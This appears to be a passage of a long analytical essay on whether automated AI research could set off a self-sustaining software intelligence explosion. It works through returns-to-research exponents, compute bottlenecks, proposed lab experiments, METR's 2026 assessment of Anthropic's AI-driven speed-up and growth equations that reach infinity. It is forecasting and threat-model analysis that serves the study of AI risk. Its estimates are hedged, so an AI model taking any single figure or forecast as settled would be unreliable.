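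The two exponents behind r may also carry over differently from human to AI researchers. β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, depends mostly on the problem, not on who is working on it. λ, which falls as researchers duplicate more of each other's work, depends on the researchers. Thousands of AI copies might share results instantly and waste less work than people do, or they might all try the same thing. If β is 0.5 and λ is 0.6, r is 1.2. If AI researchers duplicate more work and λ drops to 0.45, r falls to 0.9. Historical estimates of r don't indicate whether AI researchers will duplicate more work than people do or less.

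Past data are therefore most useful for predicting the first stage after automation, when the remaining ideas still resemble those people have been finding. They are a much weaker guide to what happens after software has improved another thousandfold.

### Experiments that would measure the returns

Ho and Whitfill believe that researchers have already learned most of what they can from theory and existing data, and that experiments would now be more informative. For example, researchers could train models under controlled conditions, varying the data and the algorithms separately, to find out how much each contributed to past progress, which would help correct the numerator.

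Another experiment would randomly assign compute budgets to researchers and compare how much each group improves its algorithms. If groups with little compute do nearly as well as those with more, compute should count for less in the measure of research effort, and a fixed stock of chips would limit progress less. They also propose testing whether the methods that work best in small training runs also work best in large ones.

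These experiments would be expensive because testing a method at the largest scale takes as much compute as training a leading model, which only a few companies can afford. Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to randomise both staff and compute, and suggest two cheaper versions. A company could use AI agents in place of human researchers, or ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. The survey would cost almost nothing, but managers may be no better at judging this than employees are at judging how much AI speeds them up.

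None of these proposals measures β directly. To do that, an experiment would have to hold effort constant and vary the starting point, for example by giving equally skilled teams the best training programs of 2020, 2023 and 2026 and comparing how much each team improves its program in a month. If the gains shrink sharply from the oldest program to the newest, β is large. This experiment is hard to run because today's researchers already know what worked after 2020, and today's AI models have been trained on their papers. An agent whose training data ended in 2020 would lack that information, but it would also be too weak to do the research.

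## Can more thinking make up for limited compute?

An estimate of r treats research effort as a single quantity, but when the stock of chips is fixed, only the labour part of that effort can grow. If AI researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments, adding more researchers achieves little. How much this limits progress depends on how well researchers can substitute extra thinking for experiments, for example by choosing experiments more carefully or learning more from each one.

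### The ceiling on research effort

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution. Let L be research labour, human and AI together, and let E be the compute available for experiments. If both equal 1 today and both matter equally, research effort is

R = [½E^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The number ρ sets how easily one input replaces the other. Many economists instead quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ is 0, σ is 1 and the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function that Cotra and Davidson used. When σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and enough thinking could replace experiments altogether. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits the result.

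If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. If E stays at 1, research effort can never exceed (½)^(1/ρ). For ρ = −0.5, that limit is (½)^(−2), or 4 times today's effort, no matter how many AI researchers the company runs or how clever they are.

| ρ | σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
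| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | no ceiling |

The row for ρ = −1 is Amdahl's law for a job in which AI cannot speed up half the work. The rows are close together at first. Ten times the labour raises effort 2.3-fold at ρ = −0.5 and 3.2-fold at ρ = 0, even though effort can never rise more than 4-fold at ρ = −0.5 and has no limit at ρ = 0. METR's finding of no visible bottleneck at Anthropic is therefore weak evidence that the ceiling is high.

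A company could raise the ceiling a little by moving chips from running AI researchers to running experiments. If experiments already use half the chips, this can at most double E, and therefore the ceiling. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves the best split to future research.

### Why the loop stops, and how much that matters

In the growth equation, the growth rate of A is δ · R^λ · A^(−β). Once research effort R nears its ceiling, R^λ barely rises, while A^(−β) keeps falling because ideas get harder to find. Progress then slows, however large r is. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, note that growth could still explode if ideas got easier to find as algorithms improved. They consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed human staff could then have set off the explosion without AI.

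Acceleration ends well before effort reaches the ceiling. After full automation, labour grows in step with A, so φ, the response of research effort to better algorithms, is labour's share of the bracket in the formula:

φ = L^ρ / (1 + L^ρ)

This share, φ, is a half today and falls as labour grows if ρ is negative. Acceleration requires φ·r > 1, so it stops once labour exceeds (r − 1)^(1/|ρ|) times today's level. At r = 2.4, the value implied by Davidson and Houlden's central estimates, that limit is about 5 times today's labour if ρ is −0.2 and 29 times if ρ is −0.1. At r = 4, the limits for the same values of ρ are 243 times and about 59,000 times. If r is 2 or less, any negative ρ prevents acceleration from the start.

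The level of the ceiling still matters, because a company may make enormous progress before it slows down. The next table assumes that AI research has unlimited labour but only today's chips. It uses Davidson and Houlden's central values of 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β, and counts a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency as a normal year of software progress.

| ρ | Ceiling on effort | Software progress in the first year | Total gain in A before the pace falls back to today's |
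|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 4 | 1.8 years' worth | 28-fold |
| −0.2 | 32 | 4.5 years' worth | 4,096-fold |
| −0.1 | 1,024 | 12 years' worth | about 17 million-fold |

The pace returns to today's level after two and a half years in the first case and a little over four years in the last. None of these paths is self-sustaining acceleration, since each is fastest on its first day. But at ρ = −0.1, the initial jump alone would be as disruptive as most of the explosions forecasters describe.

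Progress may not accelerate even if limited compute puts no ceiling on it. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill consider a Cobb–Douglas function in which compute has an exponent of about two thirds. This leaves labour with an exponent of about a third, which divides the effective returns by three and lowers their central estimates of r from 1.26 to 0.42 for computer vision and from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models.

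### Estimates borrowed from factories

Researchers at Epoch AI had no good estimate of σ for AI research, so they used one from American manufacturing, where a study put σ between labour and capital at 0.7. That corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a ceiling of about 6. They argued that a bottleneck this strong would end a software-only explosion before efficiency improved tenfold. Other estimates of ρ for the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100.

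Davidson replies to this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The economic studies typically cover about a twofold change in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas an explosion would change it by many factors of ten. The studies also measure what happens when firms hire more workers, not when existing workers become cleverer or think faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers for a related forecast, the median guess was that raising every researcher to the level of the company's best would speed up progress sixfold.

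Estimates of ρ also tend to be closer to zero over longer periods. Charles Jones has suggested that a factory can't do much with a sudden influx of workers, but that firms eventually invent ways of working that suit the new mix of labour and machines. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks.

In his remaining argument, he judges which ceilings are plausible and infers ρ from them. With unlimited superintelligent researchers, a company could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early, speed up every piece of code and look for entirely different approaches to AI. He finds it implausible that this would speed up progress less than tenfold, and he doubts the limit is below thirtyfold. He therefore puts ρ most likely between −0.2 and 0. The case for this range is weaker than the case against using factory data. It rests on his judgement about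 a situation nobody has seen, though he formed that judgement partly by asking AI researchers what they would do with so much labour.

Davidson adds that values within this range give similar results until labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude. This is roughly true of the size of the speed-up, since a thousandfold increase in labour raises effort 10-fold at ρ = −0.2 and 32-fold at ρ = 0, but it isn't true of the threshold. His simulation with Houlden begins with 900 times today's research labour, far beyond the 29-fold limit for r = 2.4 and ρ = −0.1. With those values, research effort would jump 17-fold on the day of full automation, and progress would slow down from then on. For their median case to keep accelerating after the jump, ρ would have to be above about −0.05.

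Davidson estimated a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute would grow by five orders of magnitude within a year without new hardware. Ho expects stronger compute bottlenecks than Davidson does, but in his February 2026 review for Epoch AI he put the chance of a similar gain at about 15 per cent, which is within Davidson's range.

### Evidence from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ at AI companies directly, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When researchers become more expensive relative to compute, a company that wants the most research for its money will use more compute per researcher. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, which measures how easily compute and researchers can replace each other, from the size of this shift.

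In the baseline version, σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, a company would use about six times as much compute per researcher if wages doubled relative to the price of compute. If labour can replace compute this easily, a fixed stock of chips would not stop the feedback loop.

Their other version replaces compute with the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models. It gives a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, more thinking without more of these experiments would add nothing to progress.

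The same spending has different implications in the two versions. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper, wages stay the same and the largest training runs use a hundred times as much compute, so an experiment at the size of the largest model costs ten times as much. Suppose the company also spends a growing share of its budget on compute. In the baseline version, it is buying much more of something that has become cheaper, which suggests that compute readily replaces labour. In the frontier version, the company is spending more on something that has become more expensive, which suggests that labour can't readily replace it.

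The data for the baseline version are better, but still not good. Whitfill and Wu estimated many wages from job advertisements and similar sources, and their staff counts don't separate researchers from other employees. But adding the size of training runs to the calculation completely changed the answer, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right input.

The frontier version has a more serious weakness, which is that it assumes every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. Whitfill and Wu based this ratio on one report of how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024. The assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments a company could run, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed. The ratio is in doubt even for 2024, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 per cent of OpenAI's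 research and development compute went to final training runs, with the rest going to experiments. A constant error in the ratio would not affect σ, but a change in the ratio over the decade would.

Most of Whitfill and Wu's checks left the contrast intact. For DeepMind alone, where they had the best wage data, σ was 2.30 in the baseline version and −0.01 in the other. One check matters more than they suggest, because counting better algorithms as a further fall in the price of compute lowered the baseline σ to 0.89, just below the dividing line at 1. With equal weights, that implies a ceiling of about 300 times today's effort, so even the version that favours an explosion can produce a limit, although a distant one.

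### Counting experiments instead of compute

Researchers use compute to run experiments, and better algorithms reduce the compute that a given kind of experiment needs. Davidson therefore proposed treating the number of experiments, rather than the amount of compute, as the input. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of the same capability.

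When both inputs in the formula double, R doubles whatever the value of ρ. The ceiling therefore disappears, and the condition for acceleration is again r > 1, as in the simplest model of full automation.

However, the experiments may have to grow too. Researchers want to know what will work in their next large model, and better algorithms make that model more capable for the same compute. If a useful test must always use, say, 1 per cent of the compute of the largest training run, better algorithms don't let researchers run more of these tests. The number of useful experiments then depends only on the chips available, so limited compute again puts a ceiling on progress.

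An intermediate case is easy to work out. Suppose that each time A doubles, a useful experiment needs 2^s times as much effective compute. If s is 0, experiments on models of today's capability remain good enough. If s is 1, they have to keep pace with the largest model. On fixed chips the number of useful experiments grows as A^(1−s), and when ρ is negative this slower input eventually sets the pace. The loop then keeps accelerating only if

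(1 − s) · r > 1

When s is 1/2, r must exceed 2, and when s is 1, no value of r is enough. In this version, the exact value of ρ matters much less than how quickly experiments need to grow.

Better extrapolation could keep s low. Whitfill and Wu note that if a company can learn as much from an experiment a thousandth of the size, it can run a thousand times as many. One such improvement raises the ceiling but does not remove it, so to sustain acceleration, AI researchers would have to keep finding ways to learn from ever smaller experiments as their models improved. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* calls the evidence mixed. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small training runs, but small runs may become less informative as the largest ones grow.

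Davidson notes that over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. The world can therefore run fewer experiments near the frontier than it once could, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is strong evidence against a compute bottleneck only if each company's research depends on the worldwide total. The leading companies have greatly increased their own compute, and each may have kept running a similar number of tests at, for example, a thousandth of the size of its largest model. Growth in research labour could also have hidden part of the effect of running fewer experiments near the frontier.

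First-hand evidence suggests that small tests can mislead. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many software innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. Ho adds that some important methods, such as training a model to reason before it answers, would probably have done little for a model as small as GPT-2.

### Gains that appear only in large training runs

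Compute also limits progress if some of the improvements work only in large training runs.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold increase in the efficiency of language-model training between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without particular innovations and measured how much compute each needed to reach the same accuracy in predicting text. Most of the innovations reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9 compared with an older design, rather than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate reductions, because their benefits overlapped.

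Much of the missing progress seems to come from the transformer, which replaced an older kind of network called the LSTM. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the compute that notable models typically used by 2023, which was well below that of the largest training runs. They added the effect of a better balance between model size and training data, which also matters more at large scale. They reconstructed a total gain of 3,360-fold, and these two changes accounted for 88 per cent of it, measured in logarithms. In small training runs, they estimate that algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold over a decade, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's law.

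This makes the usual measure of algorithmic efficiency hard to interpret. If a company trains ever larger transformers without inventing anything, its measured algorithmic efficiency grows by about 63 per cent a year when the baseline is an LSTM, but doesn't grow when the baseline is an earlier transformer.

This problem also affects estimates of r, because they count gains that came from buying chips as research progress. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year and a factor of 1.63 comes from using the same design at larger scale, research supplies only a 1.84-fold gain. When staff is the only input counted, this correction lowers r from 1.3 to 0.7 and changes the forecast from acceleration to slowdown. Larger scale may not explain all measured progress, but the correction could be large enough to matter.

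The transformers in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters, and Ho notes that the finding relies on extending the trends about five orders of magnitude beyond the tests. A better-tuned LSTM might also have narrowed the gap. The experiments did not cover data quality or anything invented after 2023, and Ho points out that AI kept improving in the year before his review without much growth in training compute. He thinks improved data explains that progress better than scale does. Overall, he considers a software explosion less likely than he did before, though he does not rule it out.

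Good ideas are also harder to recognise when their benefits depend on scale. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports research from the University of Chicago's XLab, which found that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips might invent an architecture as important as the transformer, but discard it because it showed little benefit in a small test.

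### When training compute stops growing

The usual estimates of algorithmic efficiency assume that capability is simply effective compute, C = A·T, where T is the compute used for training. In the extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues use to illustrate dependence on scale, it is instead

C = min(A, T) · T

Better algorithms then have no effect once A exceeds T.

While both inputs grow, the two formulas can be impossible to tell apart. If A goes from 5 to 10 to 20 while T goes from 10 to 20 to 40, both give capabilities of 50, 200 and 800. Their results differ only when T stops at 40 and A keeps doubling.

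| A | T | Capability if C = A·T | Capability if C = min(A, T)·T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 800 | 800 |
| 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 80 | 40 | 3,200 | 1,600 |
| 160 | 40 | 6,400 | 1,600 |

Capability stalls at T², so better algorithms no longer produce more capable AI researchers. This path through the feedback loop then stops working, whatever r was during the years of growth. Nobody could have predicted the stall from the steady progress before it.

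The formula is deliberately extreme, and researchers might turn to other methods if compute stopped growing. Academic labs already make good use of small training runs. Nobody knows how much progress the other methods would bring.

Even if capability stalled, a company could make its existing models cheaper to run and spend the savings on more thinking. Cunningham and colleagues describe this as a separate feedback loop, which could accelerate progress when the capability loop is too weak to do so alone. This second loop appears weak for now. When METR tested AI agents on speeding up the training of a small language model, the agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their results roughly levelled off once spending on a run reached the low thousands of dollars. Human contributors had cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain, and their returns diminished much more slowly. The comparison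 uses a single agent run on one well-studied problem, so it is better evidence of that agent's limits than of the limits of AI research in general.

### An experiment inside a laboratory

The randomised trial that Cunningham and colleagues propose could measure ρ only if the teams received very different amounts of labour and compute. Ten times the labour would raise effort to 3.0 times today's level if ρ is −0.1 and 3.2 times if ρ is 0, a difference that ordinary variation between teams would hide.

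A company could create a larger difference by cutting compute than by adding people. The formula depends on the ratio of the two inputs, so a team with a hundredth of its usual compute is as unbalanced as one with a hundred times its usual labour. Cutting compute that far would reduce the team's research effort to 10 per cent of normal at ρ = 0, 6 per cent at −0.2 and 3 per cent at −0.5. If λ is 0.6, the team would make progress at about 25, 18 or 13 per cent of its usual pace.

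Because λ is also unknown, a second set of teams would need equal cuts in labour and compute. Their results would show how the pace responds to total effort, letting the company separate this from the effect of the imbalance. The trial would have to last months, since Jones's explanation implies that teams need time to find ways of working with less compute. AI agents could supply the labour in some teams, which would make ratios of a thousand or more affordable and test the kind of labour that the feedback loop would use.

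The company would then have to test each team's improvements in much larger training runs, ideally at several sizes to measure how much of their benefit depends on scale. If methods found on small budgets worked as well as those from teams with full budgets, experiments would not need to keep growing with the largest models, and s would be close to zero. If their benefits faded as the runs grew, s would be closer to 1, and a fixed stock of chips would eventually halt the acceleration.

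## How much is AI speeding up AI research now?

Until a company runs such a trial, the best evidence from inside one is METR's assessment of Anthropic. Most of the METR team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mainly because of AI. That would make AI a major aid to AI research, but a measurement of today's speed-up doesn't show how much more help each better model gives than the one before it, which is what a bootstrap point depends on.

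### How METR carried out the assessment

METR spent eleven weeks on the assessment, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic. According to the news site Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about 15 interviews with employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but it had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

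METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not try the models itself. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the dates when each model became available to most Anthropic employees as especially useful. These dates let METR place released and unreleased models on one timeline. This matters because a model can start helping to build its successor before its public release, and some models are never released.

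Anthropic redacted key evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress, which outsiders need to calculate r. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other companies how to go faster.

Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. One METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR adds that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises the redactions. None of this points to an error, but readers have to rely on METR's judgement about a question on which its own team was not unanimous.

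### How firm the factor of two is

The published case is based on Anthropic's capability index, the AECI. METR found that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as from March 2024 to October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers possible errors in each model's score, but not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. When METR tried other assumptions about how difficulty varies across benchmark tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

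This assumption matters because Anthropic's models now score close to the maximum on a growing number of benchmarks. Suppose one model raises the score on a test from 50 to 60 per cent, and a later model raises it from 90 to 95. The later gain is 1.8 times as large as the earlier one if the scale uses a logistic curve, a common choice, but 1.4 times as large if it uses a normal curve. The same test results therefore imply different amounts of acceleration depending on the curve, which is the difficulty about scales that Chalmers raised.

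Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 probably exaggerates the change. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make Anthropic's own series the better guide. Part of the apparent acceleration may also be a return to normal after an unusually slow period at Anthropic before late 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or near 3.

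Anthropic's own estimates were similar. In the public version of an August document, it said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold for automated research. These figures all come from Anthropic's data, so they support one another less than they seem to.

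The speed-up was larger than some well-informed people had expected. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had predicted a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. In a METR study from August 2025, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8 per cent. The top of METR's range for Anthropic is a tripling, three years before 2029.

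The AECI mostly covers tasks with clear answers, which may not reflect the messier work of research. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 study in which software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's automatic tests. Such scores overstate how useful a model is, but they overstate the acceleration only if the gap between scores and usefulness has widened since October 2025.

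### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. Anthropic's employees have no agreed view. One said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that some experiments once didn't seem worth the day or two of work they needed, but that people now try far more ideas with AI.

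Doubling the number of experiments should produce less than twice as many discoveries. If researchers were already choosing sensibly, the experiments they skipped were mostly the less promising ones.

Faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but compute for experiments may have contributed. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic probably gave its researchers more of it than the old trend implied. If so, part of the gain came from the extra chips. It would still be difficult to separate their contribution from AI's, since Anthropic may have supplied them because AI let its researchers use them.

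According to METR, AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". For now, AI mainly speeds up people's research, so progress still depends on how many people there are and what they choose to work on.

### A one-time step or a rate that keeps rising

A year of doubled progress could come from three patterns. Capability might have jumped once, with progress then returning to its old rate. The rate of progress might have stepped up once and stayed there. Or the rate might have risen throughout the year and still be rising. Only the third pattern would look like self-sustaining acceleration.

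The table shows all three for an imaginary index that used to gain 10 points a year. In the rising case, each quarter brings 30 per cent more progress than the quarter before.

| Time since the change | One jump in capability | One step in the rate | Rate that keeps rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 12.5 points | 5 points | 3.3 points |
| 6 months | 15 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 9 months | 17.5 | 15 | 13 |
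| 12 months | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 24 months | 30 | 40 | 78 |

After a year, all three companies have made twice the normal progress. A year later, the company with the rising rate has gained almost twice as many points as the one whose rate stepped up once. But during the first year, those two are never more than about 2.5 points apart, or three months of progress at the old rate. An index that depends on a few models with uncertain scores could easily miss a difference that small.

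The unreleased models are evidence against a single jump in capability, as Mowshowitz argued, but they are much weaker evidence that the rate is still rising. He reports that adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. A rising rate would raise the estimate, whereas a single jump would leave it about the same. But 1.7 is well inside METR's confidence interval, so the change could be noise.

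A new method can also raise the rate of progress without any feedback from AI. Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the measures, including the ECI and METR's time horizon, showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models. A new kind of model can raise the rate of progress once, and progress can then continue at the new rate without accelerating further.

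Even a rising rate of software progress doesn't establish a bootstrap point while staff and hardware are growing. At the threshold in the growth equation, the extra research effort from better AI exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so that difficulty no longer reduces the speedup from adding staff and hardware. If those inputs triple every year and λ is 0.6, the rate must rise by a factor of more than 3^0.6, or about 1.9, each year before the feedback can be strong enough to continue without that growth. The real requirement is higher, because larger training runs also make AI systems better at research, and that gain would stop too if hardware stopped growing.

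Cotra calculates that METR's central figure implies software progress 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. If that increase built up over the past twelve months, it exceeds the minimum of 1.9. If most of it came in a jump in late 2025, when causes other than AI mattered more, progress has barely sped up since and the feedback is still below the threshold. METR's lower estimate of 1.4 implies software progress only 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, which is below the minimum even if the whole increase built up during the year. A monthly series of algorithmic progress would help distinguish these cases, but Anthropic redacted the estimates that METR saw.

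### Whether each new model adds enough

In September 2026, two months before METR's assessment appeared, Cunningham and colleagues had judged the feedback too weak to sustain itself. Their condition was:

r × (gain in research effort per ECI point) × 6.5 > 1

If r = 1, each ECI point has to raise research effort by about 15 per cent. Switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Claude Opus 4.8 would have had to raise it by that much at Anthropic. A fourfold uplift over the 16 ECI points since Claude 3.7 Sonnet is only about 9 per cent per point.

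The conclusion depends on the value of r, but Cunningham and colleagues do not repeat the calculation for other values. The table applies their condition to a range of values, assuming research effort either doubles or quadruples over the 16 points. The feedback sustains itself when its strength is above 1.

| Returns to research (r) | Gain needed per ECI point | Strength if effort doubled | Strength if effort quadrupled |
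|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 18.5% | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 15.4% | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 1.5 | 10.3% | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 7.7% | 0.56 | 1.13 |
| 2.4 | 6.4% | 0.68 | 1.35 |

At r = 2, the required gain falls to about 8 per cent, so the same 9 per cent gain is enough. It is enough whenever r exceeds about 1.8, a value well within the range of published estimates. If research effort only doubled, as it would if compute supplied half of it, r would have to exceed about 3.6 for that gain to be enough.

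The 6.5-point figure is the best measured of the three numbers, but it comes from the effect of training compute on the index. It applies to algorithms only if a better algorithm and a larger training run are interchangeable. There is reason to doubt this, given the evidence that some gains appear only at large scale. If better algorithms added 4 points instead of 6.5, the required gain at r = 1 would rise from 15 per cent to 25 per cent.

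Cunningham and colleagues also estimate the gain per ECI point without relying on self-reported productivity. They multiply the share of research spending used to run AI researchers by γ, which measures how much better AI labour becomes with each point. Earlier work on the trade-off between training a better model and running a model for longer implies that γ is between 0.15 and 0.3, so an extra point is equivalent to about 16 to 35 per cent more AI labour. If AI labour accounts for a tenth of research spending and γ is 0.3, each point raises research effort by 3 per cent, a fifth of the increase needed for r = 1.

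By this method, AI labour would have to account for half the research budget to reach the threshold at r = 1, even with γ at 0.3, and a quarter at r = 2. Companies don't publish this share. The fraction of OpenAI's research compute that went to internal coding models grew 100-fold in six months, so it must have started at 1 per cent or less, but it could still be small now. The estimate of γ is also out of date and combines two studies of different tasks and models.

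METR's later evidence makes the September conclusion less certain. The fourfold uplift came from a survey of Anthropic's staff in the spring of 2026. By October, staff said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. If both figures were right, uplift tripled in about six months. The 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 took roughly a year and a half, or about one point a month. Recent progress was probably somewhat faster, so six to eight points may separate the two surveys. Uplift would then have grown by 14 to 18 per cent per point. That range straddles the threshold if r = 1 and is far above it if r = 2.

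The calculation treats two different surveys as comparable. It also counts a gain in labour as a gain in all research effort. If labour supplies half of that effort, the recent gain is 7 to 9 per cent per point, which is below the threshold at r = 1 and close to it at r = 2. The feedback has probably strengthened since Cunningham and colleagues measured it, as they expected, but these figures can't establish whether it has reached the threshold.

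### Code, surveys, trials and discoveries

Other measures track AI's help at different stages of AI development. The largest changes are in the amount of work people produce. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

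METR researcher Kwa (2026) argues that the figure still implies a researcher uplift above 2 from coding agents alone, if each line of code is as good and as concise as before. He adds that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. A simple model of the uplift is a Cobb–Douglas function in which code has a weight s in research output, so eight times as much code multiplies output by 8^s. The uplift is 2.8 if s is a half, 2 if it is a third and 1.5 if it is a fifth. If half of the code is now padding, useful code rose only fourfold, and a weight of a third gives an uplift of 1.6.

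Surveys can cover parts of the job that code counts miss, such as reading, planning and interpreting results. METR (2026) asked technical workers how much more value they produced because of AI tools around March 2026. Cunningham and colleagues report answers of 1.4 to 2 times, well below the fourfold gain Anthropic's staff reported at about the same time. The groups had different jobs and probably used different tools, so both results could be accurate. But respondents have to imagine how they would have worked without AI, and nobody can check their answers. METR also asked what payment people would accept to give up their AI tools, which makes them think about a concrete loss instead of a multiple.

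A randomised trial compares similar tasks done with and without AI, so it does not require anyone to imagine a world without AI. METR ran one in 2025 with experienced open-source developers and found that early-2025 AI tools slowed them down. This result is now of historical interest, since later data from METR (2026) suggest that newer models speed such developers up. It is still a useful starting point for the calibration, because it gives little reason to think that uplift was already high when Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared.

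Repeating the trial has become difficult because AI is now so useful. In an update on its follow-up study, METR (2026) said that developers increasingly expected large gains from AI, which affected who took part and which tasks they submitted. The study therefore missed some of the tasks on which AI would have helped most, and probably some of the heaviest AI users. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound of the speedup. Even a perfect trial of this kind would measure how long people spend on software tasks, not whether AI helps them find better training methods.

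The researcher Amy Deng examined 5,305 transcripts of METR's technical staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to see whether such records could set an upper bound on productivity gains. Adding up the hours AI saves on each task tends to overestimate the gains, because people also give AI work that they would never have done themselves.

Tests of research judgement come closer to measuring the harder part of the job. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic study that compared Claude's decisions in AI research with those of human researchers. Claude models from 2025 made the better choice half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. AI companies also report that models beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging. These tests show which parts of research AI does well, but they do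 not measure how much faster a whole company works as a result.

The most direct test available outside the AI companies is whether discoveries have become more frequent. In August 2026, Cunningham and his METR colleague Nate Rush examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate. These are records of finished results, so they don't depend on researchers' impressions of their own productivity. But the number of discoveries can also rise because more people are looking, or because AI finds many small results that people hadn't thought worth pursuing. A faster rate in mathematics or cybersecurity would show that AI can do research, but not how much it improves AI itself. The discoveries that matter most to the feedback loop are better ways to train models, and the companies that find them have strong commercial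 reasons to keep them secret.

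## Does the form of the growth equation decide the answer?

Measurements of today's speed-up cover about a year of progress, so forecasting what comes next means choosing an equation and extending it. Equations that fit the past year equally well can give completely different forecasts for the next five, and in some, capability becomes infinite on a particular date. Much of the argument over intelligence explosions has been about this infinite growth, but a bootstrap point doesn't depend on it.

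### When growth reaches infinity

Ord starts from the form that most models of the feedback loop reduce to:

dA/dt = k · A^p

The exponent p is the total effect of A on its own growth. It is unrelated to the p for parallel labour in Davidson and Houlden's model. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, p = 1 + λ − β, so p is above 1 exactly when r is above 1. A grows exponentially if p = 1 and reaches infinity in finite time if p is above 1.

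To see why, write the right-hand side as f(A), the speed of progress at level A. A small gain dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), and the time needed to climb from today's level A₀ to infinity is the sum of all these small times:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

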